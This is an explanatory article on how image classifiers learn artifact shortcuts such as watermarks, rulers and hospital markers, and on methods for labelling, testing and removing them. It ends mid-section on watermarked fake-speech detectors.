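# Removing known artifact shortcuts from image classifiers

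## Artifact shortcuts and what a repair has to achieve

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "carton" and "goldfish", or "pneumonia" and "healthy". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before it, and the last layer computes the class scores. The numbers a layer produces for an image are its activations. Each layer has weights, which are adjustable numbers that determine how it computes its activations, and a typical network has millions of them.

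Some image classifiers score well by relying on artifacts, such as a watermark, a ruler beside a skin lesion or a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray, that happened to appear with one class in the training images. Researchers have developed various methods for removing such a dependence once someone has found it.

### Why training picks up the cue

Training starts from n images x_i, each with a correct label y_i. A loss function ℓ assigns a penalty to each image, small when the network gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. An optimiser then changes the weights θ in many small steps so as to lower the average penalty:

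L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

The standard way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average loss on the training data. The formula doesn't include what the label refers to, so using any pattern of pixels that correlates with the label lowers the loss, whether the pattern shows a lung or a sticker.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, derives the weight of each cue in a simplified model. Each cue takes one of two values and agrees with the label with a fixed probability u, and the cues are independent within a class. The classifier with the lowest loss adds up the cues, giving each a weight of log(u / (1 − u)). A cue that is right half the time gets zero weight, one that is right 90% of the time gets 2.2, and one that is right 95% of the time gets 2.9. The 95% cue therefore outweighs the 90% cue when they disagree, so if the 95% cue is the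 sticker, the classifier with the lowest loss follows the sticker.

A classifier can still use an artifact when the genuine evidence is perfectly reliable. If both cues match the label in every training image, gradient descent, the usual step-by-step optimiser, ends up weighting each cue by how large it is in the input. A big, high-contrast watermark therefore gets a large weight.

Deep networks are more complicated than this model, but they have the same tendency. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a "simplicity bias", in which networks tend to use the cues that are easy to fit when several cues predict the label. These are often a texture, a colour cast or a watermark. A few counterexamples in the training set do little to prevent this, since a large network can memorise them individually.

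An artifact is a feature of an image that comes from how the image was made, stored or published, not from its subject. A shortcut is a decision rule based on a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. A classifier that recognizes ducks by the water behind them uses a shortcut, but the water is part of the scene, not an artifact. A date stamp that appears equally often in every class is an artifact, but it does not help predict the label, so training does not favor rules that use it. The core feature is the evidence the classifier is supposed to use, such as the lesion or the object.

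Training data alone cannot show which cue is the core feature. Alavi points out that two different causal accounts can produce exactly the same training data but differ on which cue will still predict the label elsewhere. Identifying the core feature therefore requires outside knowledge, for instance that a hospital's marker does not cause pneumonia.

### The carton watermark

A well-documented case comes from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs that researchers have used to train and compare classifiers for over a decade. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) noticed in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that many training images of the class "carton" have a watermark across the middle, with Chinese text naming carton factories or people to contact there. None of the carton images in the validation set, which researchers hold back for testing, has the watermark. ResNet-50,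 a widely used network, recognised only 48% of those cartons, compared with 76% of images over all classes.

Li and colleagues also drew relevance maps, which show how much each part of an image contributed to a prediction. The maps highlighted the watermark, but this was only suggestive, because the watermark lies on top of the box and a map that highlights one more or less highlights the other. They suspect this overlap is one reason earlier researchers missed the problem.

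ImageNet-W adds a watermark to every image in the ImageNet validation set, across all 1,000 classes. The watermark is the Chinese word for "shortcut" (捷径), repeated three times across the centre in half-transparent white text and a thin serif typeface. ImageNet-W is an artifact-inserted test set, meaning one in which the artifact has been added to every image to measure reliance on it. Each image also exists without the watermark, so any change in the prediction comes from the watermark. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% on the original images to 49.4% on the watermarked ones. On the carton class, its accuracy rose by 40 points, which is 20 more of the 50 carton images classified correctly.

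The 26.7-point fall comes from a text that Li and colleagues chose from several, partly because it had the largest effect. Six Chinese numerals lowered ResNet-50's overall accuracy by only 6.1 points, though they still raised carton accuracy by 22. An Arabic text lowered overall accuracy by 7.8 points and raised carton accuracy by just 4. Some of the fall therefore comes from writing any text across a picture, so the rise in carton accuracy is the better sign of the shortcut.

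Other classes also respond to the watermark. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) put random strings of seven common Chinese characters on 998 images and measured how well each class's score separated the marked images from the unmarked ones. Across 20 ImageNet-trained networks, the classes that responded included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". With Latin letters, the classes that responded most were naturally linked to text, such as "web site" and "book jacket", so their responses are harder to call mistakes.

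The ResNet-50 result is dated, and larger models already did much better in 2022. The largest version of CLIP in the original tests, trained on about two billion captioned web images, lost 3.8 points, and its carton accuracy rose by 12. No model in those tests reduced both changes to zero. CLIP's training images also include watermarked cartons, so the bigger dataset contained the same artifact.

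Researchers were still using the ImageNet-W test in 2026. In *Inhibited Self-Attention*, van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026) trained vision transformers, a newer kind of network, from scratch on ImageNet. They found that changing how the network combines parts of an image reduced its reliance on shortcuts, so the unmodified transformers still relied on them to some extent. In *SwordBench*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) adapted ImageNet-W to three large pretrained models, CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, but they used it to grade ways of removing a concept, so their results can't be added to the 2022 series. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP resists misleading correlations better than linear classifiers do but performs significantly worse when images contain text. The carton watermark is probably now a minor problem for the best models, but text in images is still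 a significant one.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Pasting works for watermarks, but a shortcut can also be exposed with unaltered images. Each image gets an artifact label, which indicates whether the image contains the artifact. Images with the same class label and artifact label form a group, so two classes and one artifact make four groups.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 chest radiographs, half show pneumonia. A hospital marker appears on 95% of the pneumonia images and 5% of the healthy ones. The table compares a classifier that uses only the marker with one that uses only the lungs and is 90% accurate in every group.

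| Group | Images | Reads only the marker | Reads only the lungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, marker | 4,750 | 100% | 90% |
| Pneumonia, no marker | 250 | 0% | 90% |
| Healthy, marker | 250 | 0% | 90% |
| Healthy, no marker | 4,750 | 100% | 90% |
| All images | 10,000 | 95% | 90% |

Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. It is 0% for the marker reader and 90% for the lung reader. Any hospital that does not use the marker would want the lung reader, although the marker reader has higher average accuracy. Letting the network use both cues does not help. Alavi's rule gives the marker a weight of 2.9 and the lungs a weight of 2.2, so the combined classifier gives the same answer as the marker reader on every image and misclassifies the same 500 patients.

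Ordinary testing would not reveal this, because a test set from the same hospitals has the same 95-to-5 split and the marker reader scores 95% again. Delzer and Bender say that validation and test images often carry the same misleading correlations as the training images, and the failure appears only after deployment.

In most measured cases, accuracy does not fall all the way to 0%. Alavi pasted photographs of birds onto land and water scenes and added a stock-photo watermark, so that the background matched the class 95% of the time and the watermark 90%. A ResNet-50 with standard training scored 98.9% on ordinary test images and 66.5% in the worst group. How much a network relies on an artifact depends partly on how common the artifact is in the training set. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) compares horse-or-zebra classifiers whose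 training sets had different shares of watermarked images. With about a quarter of the images watermarked, the watermark changed test accuracy by 3.6 points. In the most extreme case, it changed accuracy by 50 points, because the classifier had learned only the watermark and called every clean image a horse.

### What counts as a repair

A repair has to stop the classifier's predictions from depending on the artifact, so that adding the artifact to an image or removing it does not change the prediction. The network's activations may still encode an artifact such as a watermark, as long as the class scores do not depend on it.

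Hiding an artifact inside the network may not stop the classifier from relying on it. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran a classifier on two versions of an image, with and without a cue. They then replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the cue-free version, one layer at a time. In early layers, the swap undid most of the cue's effect on the prediction. In late layers it did not, and by then the difference between the two versions had spread well beyond the cue's location. Wang and Lu distinguish a cue that is "no longer visible" from one that is "no longer relied upon"; a repair has to achieve the second.

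A repaired classifier has to rely on the core feature, because one that labelled every image "healthy" would also be perfectly independent of the marker. But a network trained with an easy shortcut may never have learned the core feature, so the same repair can be nearly sufficient or nearly useless depending on what the network learned beforehand. Alavi trained a small network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in images with four added artifacts (a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating). The network scored 99.2% on ordinary test images and 0% in the worst group. Refitting only its final layer, on images with the artifacts randomised, raised the worst group to 19.0%, because a final layer can only reweigh what the earlier layers compute. Retraining the whole network raised it to 71.3%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone. With the bird photographs, where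 the network had been pretrained on ImageNet, refitting the final layer reached 95.7%.

Networks often use several shortcuts at once, and a repair that removes one can leave the network relying more on another, which Li and colleagues compare to a game of Whac-A-Mole. A repair's coverage is the set of shortcuts it addresses, out of all those the network uses. A repair should at least not increase the network's reliance on the shortcuts it doesn't cover.

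### Why ordinary accuracy may fall

In the radiograph example, a perfect repair turns the classifier that reads the marker into one that reads the lungs, and accuracy on ordinary test data falls from 95% to 90%. If the two classifiers' errors are independent, then out of 10,000 patients, the repaired classifier gets 450 right that the original got wrong, and 950 wrong that the original got right. In those 950 cases, the lungs were misleading and the marker happened to give the correct answer. Accuracy falls because the marker carried information about the label in that hospital's data, and the repair deliberately discards that information. Alavi calls this loss the "in-distribution price" of robustness.

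Li and colleagues measured something similar on UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which both the background and a nearby object match the type of car 95% of the time. A model with standard training scored 97.6% on ordinary data and 69.2 points lower when both cues were misleading. A method that fits a separate classifier for each combination of background and object eliminated that gap but scored 89.0% on ordinary data.

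However, a fall in accuracy does not prove that a repair worked. Another method in the same comparison cut every group down to the size of the smallest, and its ordinary accuracy dropped to 71.1%. The smallest groups in UrbanCars have about ten images each, so that method trained on roughly 80 of the 8,000 images, and lack of data probably explains much of the loss. A repair also does not have to lower accuracy. ImageNet's validation images of cartons have no watermark, so the carton shortcut did not raise accuracy there, and training with random watermarks lowered ResNet-50's overall accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

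### Where one can intervene

The earliest place to intervene is the data. One can crop out or paint over the artifact, add it at random to images of every class, discard the affected images, or resample so that the artifact no longer predicts the label. Alternatively, one can keep the images as they are and change the training objective, by giving more weight to the group with the highest loss or by penalizing class scores that change with the artifact.

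Other methods act on the activations of a trained network. They need an artifact direction, a vector v in activation space along which images with and without the artifact differ. This vector is one kind of concept activation vector (CAV). If v has length 1 and h is an image's activation vector, then h − (v·h)v is h with its component along v removed. Zaigrajew and colleagues use this operation in their benchmark.

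The remaining option is to change the network's weights. Last-layer retraining refits only the final linear layer and keeps the rest of the network fixed. Another method switches off the units that respond most strongly to the artifact, as Bykov and colleagues did for watermarks. The computation that repair methods require ranges from a single subtraction per image to a full training run. Most also need labels for which images contain the artifact, and Delzer and Bender warn that these are rarely available in practice.

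## Turning a suspected cue into labels, directions and test sets

Someone who suspects that a classifier relies on a ruler or a watermark usually has only a handful of example images. But depending on the method, a repair needs artifact labels for many images, a mask of the pixels the artifact covers, an artifact direction, or a copy of the artifact to paste into other images.

| Repair | What it needs before it can start |
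|---|---|
| Cropping out or painting over the artifact | A mask for each affected image |
| Adding the artifact at random to all classes | A copy of the artifact, with its transparency |
| Discarding or resampling images | An artifact label for every training image |
| Giving more weight to the worst group | An artifact label for every training and validation image |
| Last-layer retraining | Artifact labels for a smaller set with images from every group |
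| Removing or penalising an artifact direction | Artifact labels for a sample of images, with both kinds in at least one class |
| Penalising reliance on a region of the image | A mask for each affected image |
| Switching off units | Images with and without the artifact, to find the units |

Labels are a sensible place to start because they are enough to fit a direction, which can produce approximate masks, and a mask can cut out a copy of the artifact to paste. Errors in the labels carry through to the direction, the masks and the pasted copies. Only one of the five repair methods that Delzer and Bender compared works without artifact labels, and it needs a person or a trusted model to judge edited images instead.

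### Labels from clusters of relevance maps

Large datasets have too many images to check by hand, and artifacts do not reliably stand out in a network's activations. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, put a small grey patch on a quarter of the airplane images in a training set, then ranked the airplane images by how unusual their activations were. The ranking was barely better than chance at finding the patched images, because a patched airplane is still an airplane and its activations look normal for the class. The ranking was perfect when the patched images were pictures of other things relabelled "airplane", as in a deliberate attack.

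Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) groups images by what the network used to classify them. It works on one class at a time:

1. Compute a relevance map for each image. The usual method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the class score and passes it back through the network. Each neuron divides its share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, until the whole score lies on the pixels.
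2. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it. The similarities form a matrix S.
3. Compute L = I − D⁻¹S, where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix holding the row sums of S. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues give each image a short list of coordinates, and images with many links between them end up close together.
4. Cluster the coordinates, and have a person look at images from each cluster. If a cluster shows an artifact, its images get the artifact label.

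ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so Anders and colleagues also ranked the classes by how cleanly their clusters separate. They found clusters for a watermark on garbage trucks and the Chinese watermark on cartons. Two years later, Li and colleagues built ImageNet-W around the carton watermark. A high separation score was a good sign of an artifact, but some of the 20 lowest-scoring classes had artifacts too. The clearest cluster can also be harmless. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters were ordinary pictures of swimming trunks, and only the third, which showed men's bare torsos, indicated a shortcut.

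SpRAy can miss a shortcut even when the artifact is obvious to a person. Anders and colleagues coloured 20% of the training images of one handwritten digit, trained a network, and repeated this for all ten digits. They then coloured every validation image to find out which networks had learned the colour. For five digits, accuracy fell below 30% and the clusters separated well. The network trained with coloured 8s also tended to classify coloured digits as 8s, but its separation score was close to zero.

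An artifact whose position varies is difficult to find from pixel-level maps. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) found that images with a black microscope circle, which is always in the same place, formed their own cluster, while images with rulers were scattered across all the clusters. Clustering the relevance of neurons in a later layer brought the ruler images together. Very common artifacts are difficult to find for a different reason, which is that they no longer look like outliers. Images of the digestive tract that showed an insertion tube, for example, formed a coherent group but not an outlying one.

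Subtle cues and very small groups are even harder to label. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy on datasets whose smallest groups had eight training images and two validation images, and they report that it performs poorly with such imbalance. It also did worse when the misleading cue for "blond" was the person's gender, because gender shows in many small features at once and the relevance maps did not form clear clusters. Missing small groups is a serious limitation because group-based repairs depend most on the rare images that break the correlation, and eight such images are easily lost in a larger cluster.

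### Finding the remaining images

Clusters give a first, incomplete set of labels. Pahde and colleagues extend it with a loop in which a person checks only the likeliest candidates:

1. Mark the few images known to contain the artifact, and treat all others as artifact-free for now.
2. Fit an artifact direction h to the activations a(x) of one layer.
3. Score every image currently marked artifact-free by its projection onto the direction, s(x) = h·a(x).
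4. Inspect the images with the highest scores and correct their labels by hand.
5. Refit the direction with the corrected labels, and repeat until the labels stop changing.
6. Use the final direction to find where the artifact lies in each affected image.

In the last step, relevance propagation starts from h·a(x) instead of a class score and maps the pixels that contributed to the artifact score. Otsu's method, which picks a brightness threshold automatically, then turns the map into a binary mask.

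The ranking works well. Pahde and colleagues measured it by average precision, which is 1 if every affected image ranks above every clean one. In VGG16, an older image network, the best direction scored 0.93 for rulers beside skin lesions, while the best single neuron scored 0.68. For band-aids, the best direction scored 1.00 and the best neuron 0.44. Single neurons sometimes score higher than directions. For pacemakers in chest radiographs, one neuron in a ResNet-50 scored 0.95, while the best direction in that network scored 0.83. The choice of layer also matters. The pacemaker direction scored 0.16 in an early layer of VGG16 and 0.87 in a later one.

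Several high-scoring images with no artifact label contained a ruler or a pacemaker that earlier annotators had missed. However, the scores above come from directions fitted to existing labels, so they don't show how few starting images the loop needs. The loop also never rechecks images already marked as affected, so false positives stay in the data. And if all the starting images show one type of ruler, images with a different type may rank too low for anyone to inspect.

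Masks are less dependable than labels. For timestamps added to the digestive-tract images, the best automatic masks had an overlap of 0.68 with the true area (shared area divided by combined area). For the microscope circle, the best overlap was 0.16, because the networks responded only to the circle's edge. Such a mask shows what the network uses, but it would work poorly for cutting the whole artifact out of the picture. The best layer for masks was often not the best for ranking.

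### Two ways to estimate a direction

The traditional way to find an artifact direction is to train a linear classifier, or probe, that predicts the artifact label from the activations, and then use its weight vector. With labels t_i equal to 1 or 0, activations a_i and an offset b, one common version minimises

Σ (t_i − h·a_i − b)² + λ‖h‖²

where λ controls a penalty on large weights. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose predicting the activations from the label instead, which means minimising

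Σ ‖a_i − t_i h − b‖²

where b is now a vector. The solution is h = cov(a, t) / var(t). For yes-or-no labels, this is simply the average activation with the artifact minus the average without it. They call it a Pattern-CAV.

The weight vector of a classifier trained to detect the artifact can differ from the direction in which the artifact moves the activations, because the weights also cancel noise. Suppose the artifact raises neuron 1 by one unit and leaves neuron 2 alone, while the photograph's overall brightness moves both neurons equally. The best way to detect the artifact is to subtract neuron 2 from neuron 1, which cancels out brightness. The weight vector is then close to (1, −1), about 45 degrees away from the artifact's actual effect of (1, 0). The difference between the average activations with and without the artifact gives (1, 0), because average brightness is the same in both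 sets of images.

To check this in real networks, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images with and without an inserted artifact or other feature, and took the change in activations within each pair as the true direction. On three datasets, Pattern-CAVs were closer to the true direction than classifier weights were in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, though classifier weights were better at separating images with the feature from images without it. It therefore makes sense to use a classifier to rank images in the annotation loop, and a Pattern-CAV for a repair that removes or penalises the direction.

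A Pattern-CAV still captures more than the artifact if the two sets of images differ in other ways. In the hypothetical radiographs with a hospital marker, 95% of the images with the marker show pneumonia, compared with 5% of those without it. If the marker and pneumonia have additive effects on the activations, the difference between the two sets' average activations equals the marker's effect plus 0.9 times the effect of pneumonia. Removing that direction would remove much of the evidence for the disease. Delzer and Bender therefore advise fitting the direction on images from a single class. Comparing pneumonia images with and without the marker leaves only the marker's effect if the patients are otherwise similar.

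### Probes that succeed without the concept

That proviso often fails, and a probe's accuracy does not reveal the failure. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object, such as horses and cars, on the activations of a ResNet-50. For each object they then trained a second probe, using as positives only images that did not contain the object but that the first probe had misclassified as containing it. The positives for the second "horse" probe, for example, were all images without horses.

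The second probes were right 74% of the time on ordinary test images, compared with 81% for the normal probes and 50% for guessing. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which tend to appear in similar rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

Some of that 0.62 comes from the procedure itself, because the second probe was trained on the first probe's mistakes. In a separate test that avoids this problem, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones that did not contain the object. Accuracy fell from 83% to 55% for classifier probes and from 80% to 54% for Pattern-CAVs. Probes trained to match the object's outline fell only from 63% to 59%, so the odd look of the edited images probably doesn't explain the larger falls. The classifier probes relied heavily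 on backgrounds, and Pattern-CAVs were no better.

More data doesn't help a Pattern-CAV much either. If 99 of 100 horse images show a pasture, the one exception hardly changes the average, whereas a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit that image. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest that Pattern-CAVs may still suit removing shortcuts because they capture everything correlated with the unwanted cue. But some of that may be worth keeping. For instance, if doctors mostly placed rulers beside large lesions, a ruler direction would include lesion size, even when fitted within one class.

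Their results support two modest improvements. One is to use a single weight for each type of feature wherever it appears in the image, which raised the accuracy of classifier probes on random backgrounds from 55% to 57%. The other is to train with object masks, which gave the best result, 61%, when combined with single weights. Unlike a horse, a watermark can also be copied onto clean images. Pahde and colleagues did this and measured how the activations changed between each clean image and its watermarked version. Averaging those changes gives a single direction. Only the watermark differs within each pair, so background and lesion size cancel out. The remaining risk is that the pasted copy differs from the real artifact.

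### Building the test sets

An artifact-inserted test set needs a copy of the artifact and a rule for blending it in. Anders and colleagues cut watermarks out of affected images by hand and combined them with clean images pixel by pixel:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αz

Here x is the clean image, z holds the colours of the watermark, and α is its opacity at each pixel, from 0 where there is no watermark to 1 where it hides the image completely. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues use automatic masks to cut out band-aids and rulers, and they warn that this kind of evaluation is error-prone. A badly cut band-aid may have little effect on a classifier that relies on real ones.

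Selecting images without the artifact is a better way to build an artifact-free test set than removing the artifact from affected images. Anders and colleagues point out that an opaque watermark destroys the pixels beneath it, so adding an artifact is easier than removing one. The selection depends on good labels, which is another reason to run the annotation loop on the test images too. The test set with inserted artifacts should then use the same clean images, as ImageNet-W does.

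The gap between the two sets can be large. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues added the microscope circle to 20% of the melanoma images in a training set of skin lesions. The VGG16 classifier trained on that set was right on 85% of the clean test images and 25% of the same images with the circle. The share of other lesions that it called melanoma rose from 4% to 88%. As with the carton watermark, this direction of the mistakes is better evidence of a shortcut than the drop in accuracy. The same two sets can later be used to check whether a repair has worked, as they were for the methods the paper compared.

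### Artifacts that overlap or spread

These tools work best for an artifact with clear edges that lies away from the core feature. If a ruler crosses a lesion, a mask of the ruler also covers part of the lesion, and painting over the masked area removes evidence that the classifier should use. A ruler pasted over a lesion can also lower accuracy by hiding the lesion, so the test set should include images with the ruler pasted beside the lesion.

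A change in brightness or colour has no edges, so it cannot have a useful mask, but a direction can still capture it. Pahde and colleagues brightened 10% of the chest radiographs showing an enlarged heart, and directions in the later layers of VGG16 ranked all the brightened images above the others. This was an easy case because the change was artificial and they knew which images had it. They warn that in real skin images, the colours that indicate a lesion may share directions with natural variation in skin tone, in which case no single direction separates the two cleanly.

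Scanner and laboratory colours also have no neutral version. Delzer and Bender used microscope images of tissue from two hospitals, one with a pink cast and the other more purple. Every image has one cast or the other, so an artifact-free test set isn't possible, and the choice of which hospital counts as "artifact" is arbitrary. They instead built a balanced test set of 6,800 images, with 1,700 for each combination of hospital and diagnosis. This set shows whether accuracy depends on the hospital, but not how the classifier would label the same tissue in the other hospital's colours. Testing that would require a realistic conversion between the two colour casts, and the results would be misleading if the conversion also altered the cells.

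Yes-or-no labels are also crude for artifacts that vary by degree. In another of Delzer and Bender's datasets, every photograph of a face has a watermark, and the watermark's opacity correlates with smiling. They count a watermark as present if its opacity is above 0.5. Watermarks at 0.49 and 0.51 are nearly identical but get opposite labels, while one at 0.51 gets the same label as a fully opaque one. For a cue like this, a test set with several levels of opacity would be more informative than one with a single level.

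## Editing the training images

The most direct repair is to change the training images until the artifact no longer predicts the label, and then retrain the classifier at least partly. In roughly increasing order of effort, one can drop the affected images, remove the artifact from them, paste it onto images of every class, or generate new images that break the correlation. None of these methods depends on the network's design.

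### Dropping the affected images

Dropping images that contain the artifact requires only artifact labels, but it assumes that the labels are nearly complete and that the remaining images still cover every class. The main drawback, as Anders and colleagues note, is that the dropped images also contain evidence the classifier should learn from. In the hypothetical radiographs, dropping every image with the hospital marker would leave 4,750 healthy patients but only 250 with pneumonia. If most images contain the artifact, one can instead keep only those images, because an artifact present in every image cannot help the classifier distinguish between classes.

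Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, tested dropping images on a set of 29,967 photographs of skin lesions from ISIC, a public archive. Many of the archive's photographs of benign lesions show a coloured patch used to calibrate colour. The researchers used a vision-language model, which writes text about images, to describe the photographs in short phrases. The phrases included "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch", although nobody had told the model about patches. The researchers then picked the ten clusters of phrases that best matched a collection of photographs of benign lesions known to show patches, and dropped the 6,463 training images that scored highest on those clusters. Of the dropped images, 95.5% contained a patch, and the filter caught 83.4% of all images with patches.

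They then refitted a linear classifier on the remaining images and pasted patches onto malignant test images that it had classified correctly. The patch led to a wrong answer on 74.9% of such images before the filtering and still did so on 59.9% afterwards.

The images that the filter missed are probably one reason for the small improvement. If the two detection rates apply to the training set, about 1,200 affected images stayed in it, all benign. The linear classifier also still received scores for the phrases that describe patches.

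Even if a filter left no patches in the training images, training would not teach the network to ignore them, because the network's response to a patch would never affect the training loss.

### Stripping the artifact out

Stripping keeps the affected images and edits only the pixels the artifact covers. It assumes one can find those pixels in every image, and that whatever replaces them carries no information about the label.

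Cropping takes the least effort, but it works only if the artifact lies near the edge and the core feature does not, as with some markers on radiographs. A plain box can cover an artifact anywhere in the image. However, if only images of benign lesions contain patches, only those images get boxes, and the box predicts the label as well as the patch did.

Crude edits can also leave traces of what they cover. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) reports that a standard network still correctly classified 26.4% of 1,000 bird photographs after the bird was blurred, and 13.3% after it was greyed out. The network may have based some of those answers on the surroundings, but inpainting, in which a generative model fills the hole with plausible pixels, removed substantially more of the evidence.

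In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) used inpainting to remove the ISIC patches. In their copy of the archive, 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images had a patch and none of the 2,506 malignant ones did. They trained an inpainting network on images without patches, so that it would fill holes with skin, and used it to replace the patches in the training set. Their masks, taken from earlier work, did not always cover the whole patch, so they enlarged them slightly. If a rim of colour is left visible, the network may restore the patch instead of removing it.

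The classifier retrained on these images no longer depended on patches to recognise benign lesions. Removing the patch from a benign test image changed the diagnosis in 0.6% of cases, compared with 21.1% for the original classifier. But adding a patch to a malignant image still changed a correct diagnosis to "benign" in 33.5% of cases, down from 69.5%. Inpainting the same areas had little effect, so the patches were not simply hiding the lesions. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the classifier's answers were unreliable because its new training images contained no patches, a gap that dropping images also leaves.

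Inpainting can also introduce a new cue. Every inpainted training image was benign, so a network could learn that traces of inpainting mean "benign". To check for this, Nauta and colleagues inpainted random areas of test images that had no patch, and they report little evidence of a new shortcut. However, random inpainting lowered the share of malignant lesions that the retrained classifier caught from 86.8% to 79.3%, compared with a drop from 90.2% to 87.0% for the original classifier. The difference between the two drops amounts to about 20 lesions out of roughly 500, which would fit a weak new shortcut but doesn't prove one. Nauta and colleagues propose inpainting random areas during training as well. If both classes get the same treatment, the traces no longer predict the label.

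A "lens" network can strip shortcuts without masks or artifact labels. Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, adapted the idea from Minderer and colleagues, who had used it for networks that learn without class labels. The lens sits in front of the classifier and has two parts. One produces a mask A, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the other produces replacement pixels R. The classifier then receives

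I′ = A·R + (1 − A)·I

where I is the original image. Training adjusts the classifier to lower the classification loss and the lens to raise it, so the lens learns to cover whatever the classifier relies on most. A penalty applies if the mask covers more than a set share of the image. The lens can therefore cover a logo cheaply, but not a whole bird.

In one test, a classifier learned to tell geese from pelicans using training images with an added logo that revealed the class. Without the lens, it scored 51.9% on clean test images, barely better than guessing. With the lens, it scored 74.1%, close to the 78.9% that the ordinary classifier reached when the training images had no logo. The lens helped less with a text watermark across the whole picture, raising accuracy from 52.4% to 61.0%.

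The method assumes that shortcuts are small and core features are large, so it could erase the evidence for a diagnosis that depends on one small spot. It also requires a reasonable guess at the artifact's size. When Müller and colleagues set much too high a limit on the share of the image the lens could alter, the lens altered too much and accuracy on clean images fell.

### Pasting the artifact onto every class

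Pasting makes the artifact uninformative by adding it to images of the other classes. Anders and colleagues use the same blend for training images as for their test sets:

h(x) = (1 − a)x + az

As before, x is the clean image, z the mark and a its opacity at each pixel. Solving for the clean image gives x = (h(x) − az) / (1 − a), which shows why removing a mark is harder than adding one. If the mark is half transparent and a and z are known exactly, the formula recovers the photograph. At an opacity of 0.9, it magnifies any error in the stored pixels tenfold, and at an opacity of 1 it divides by zero.

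Pasting is often safer than stripping for two other reasons. It needs only one good copy of the artifact, whereas stripping needs an accurate mask for every affected image. It also trains the network on images that contain the artifact but whose labels do not depend on it, which neither dropping nor stripping does. The method assumes that the pasted copies resemble the real artifact and vary as it does in size, position and colour. Pasting requires extra training and hides whatever the pasted marks cover.

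Anders and colleagues call their version augmentative class artifact compensation (A-ClArC). It starts with a classifier that has already learned the shortcut and fine-tunes it, which means continuing the training from its current weights:

1. Cut the mark out of affected images to get z and a.
2. During training, replace a set share of the images in every class with h(x), and keep their labels.
3. Update the weights with the usual classification loss.
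4. Compare accuracy on ordinary test images and on an artifact-inserted test set.

The share in step 2 has to be chosen carefully when the artifact is common in one class. Suppose one pastes the hospital marker onto half of the unmarked radiographs, regardless of diagnosis. That leaves 2,375 unmarked healthy images and 125 unmarked pneumonia images. The ratio is still 19 to 1, so the absence of the marker predicts "healthy" as well as before. To balance the classes, one would have to paste the marker onto 4,500 of the 4,750 unmarked healthy images and none of the pneumonia images. Each class would then have 4,750 marked and 250 unmarked images.

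Equation 10 in the preprint reverses the artifact label. It assigns 0 to images with the artifact and 1 to images without it, while the rest of the paper uses 1 for images with it. Following equation 10 literally would paste a second mark onto marked images and add none to clean images. The preprint also swaps a and 1 − a in one statement of the blending formula. The version above is the one Anders and colleagues describe for their image experiments.

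They first tested the method on the coloured handwritten digits. After fine-tuning with the colour in all ten classes, every network was almost as accurate on coloured digits as on ordinary ones, where it scored about 99%.

The results on ImageNet were more mixed. Anders and colleagues fine-tuned a VGG16 network separately for each mark, on 100 classes for ten passes through the data. As a control, they gave the same network the same amount of extra training on unedited images. The table compares the two resulting networks on validation images with the mark added.

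| Mark and its class | Result of pasting, compared with the control |
|---|---|
| Chinese characters across the centre, "carton" | Clear gain |
| Jigsaw cutting pattern, "jigsaw puzzle" | Clear gain, to about 50% accuracy after the control had collapsed |
| Mannequin head, "stole" (a shawl) | Slight gain |
| Watermark in the bottom left corner, "garbage truck" | Very slight gain at best |
| Small Alibaba watermark in the bottom right corner, "carton" | No visible gain |
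| Rounded image corners, "stole" | Little effect of the mark on either network |

Pasting did not visibly lower accuracy on ordinary images for any of the marks. Adding the marks in the lower half of the table had little effect even on the control, so there was little to repair, and the weak results there do not mean that pasting failed. Anders and colleagues suggest that the Alibaba watermark often falls outside the random crops used in training.

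The garbage-truck result surprised the researchers, and relevance maps showed that the network relied less on the watermark after fine-tuning. Average accuracy over 100 classes may be too coarse to show a shortcut that affects one of them. The share of marked images that the network classifies as "garbage truck" would be a more sensitive measure, as the rise in carton accuracy was for the carton watermark.

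### A nearly complete repair in audio

Pasting has also worked on speech recordings. Some speech generators add an inaudible watermark so that people can later identify their output as synthetic. *The Watermark Shortcut* (Müller and Debus, 2026) shows that a detector of fake speech can therefore learn the rule "watermark means fake". Müller and Debus trained one detector on clean recordings and an otherwise identical one on data in which every fake had a watermark. They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common.

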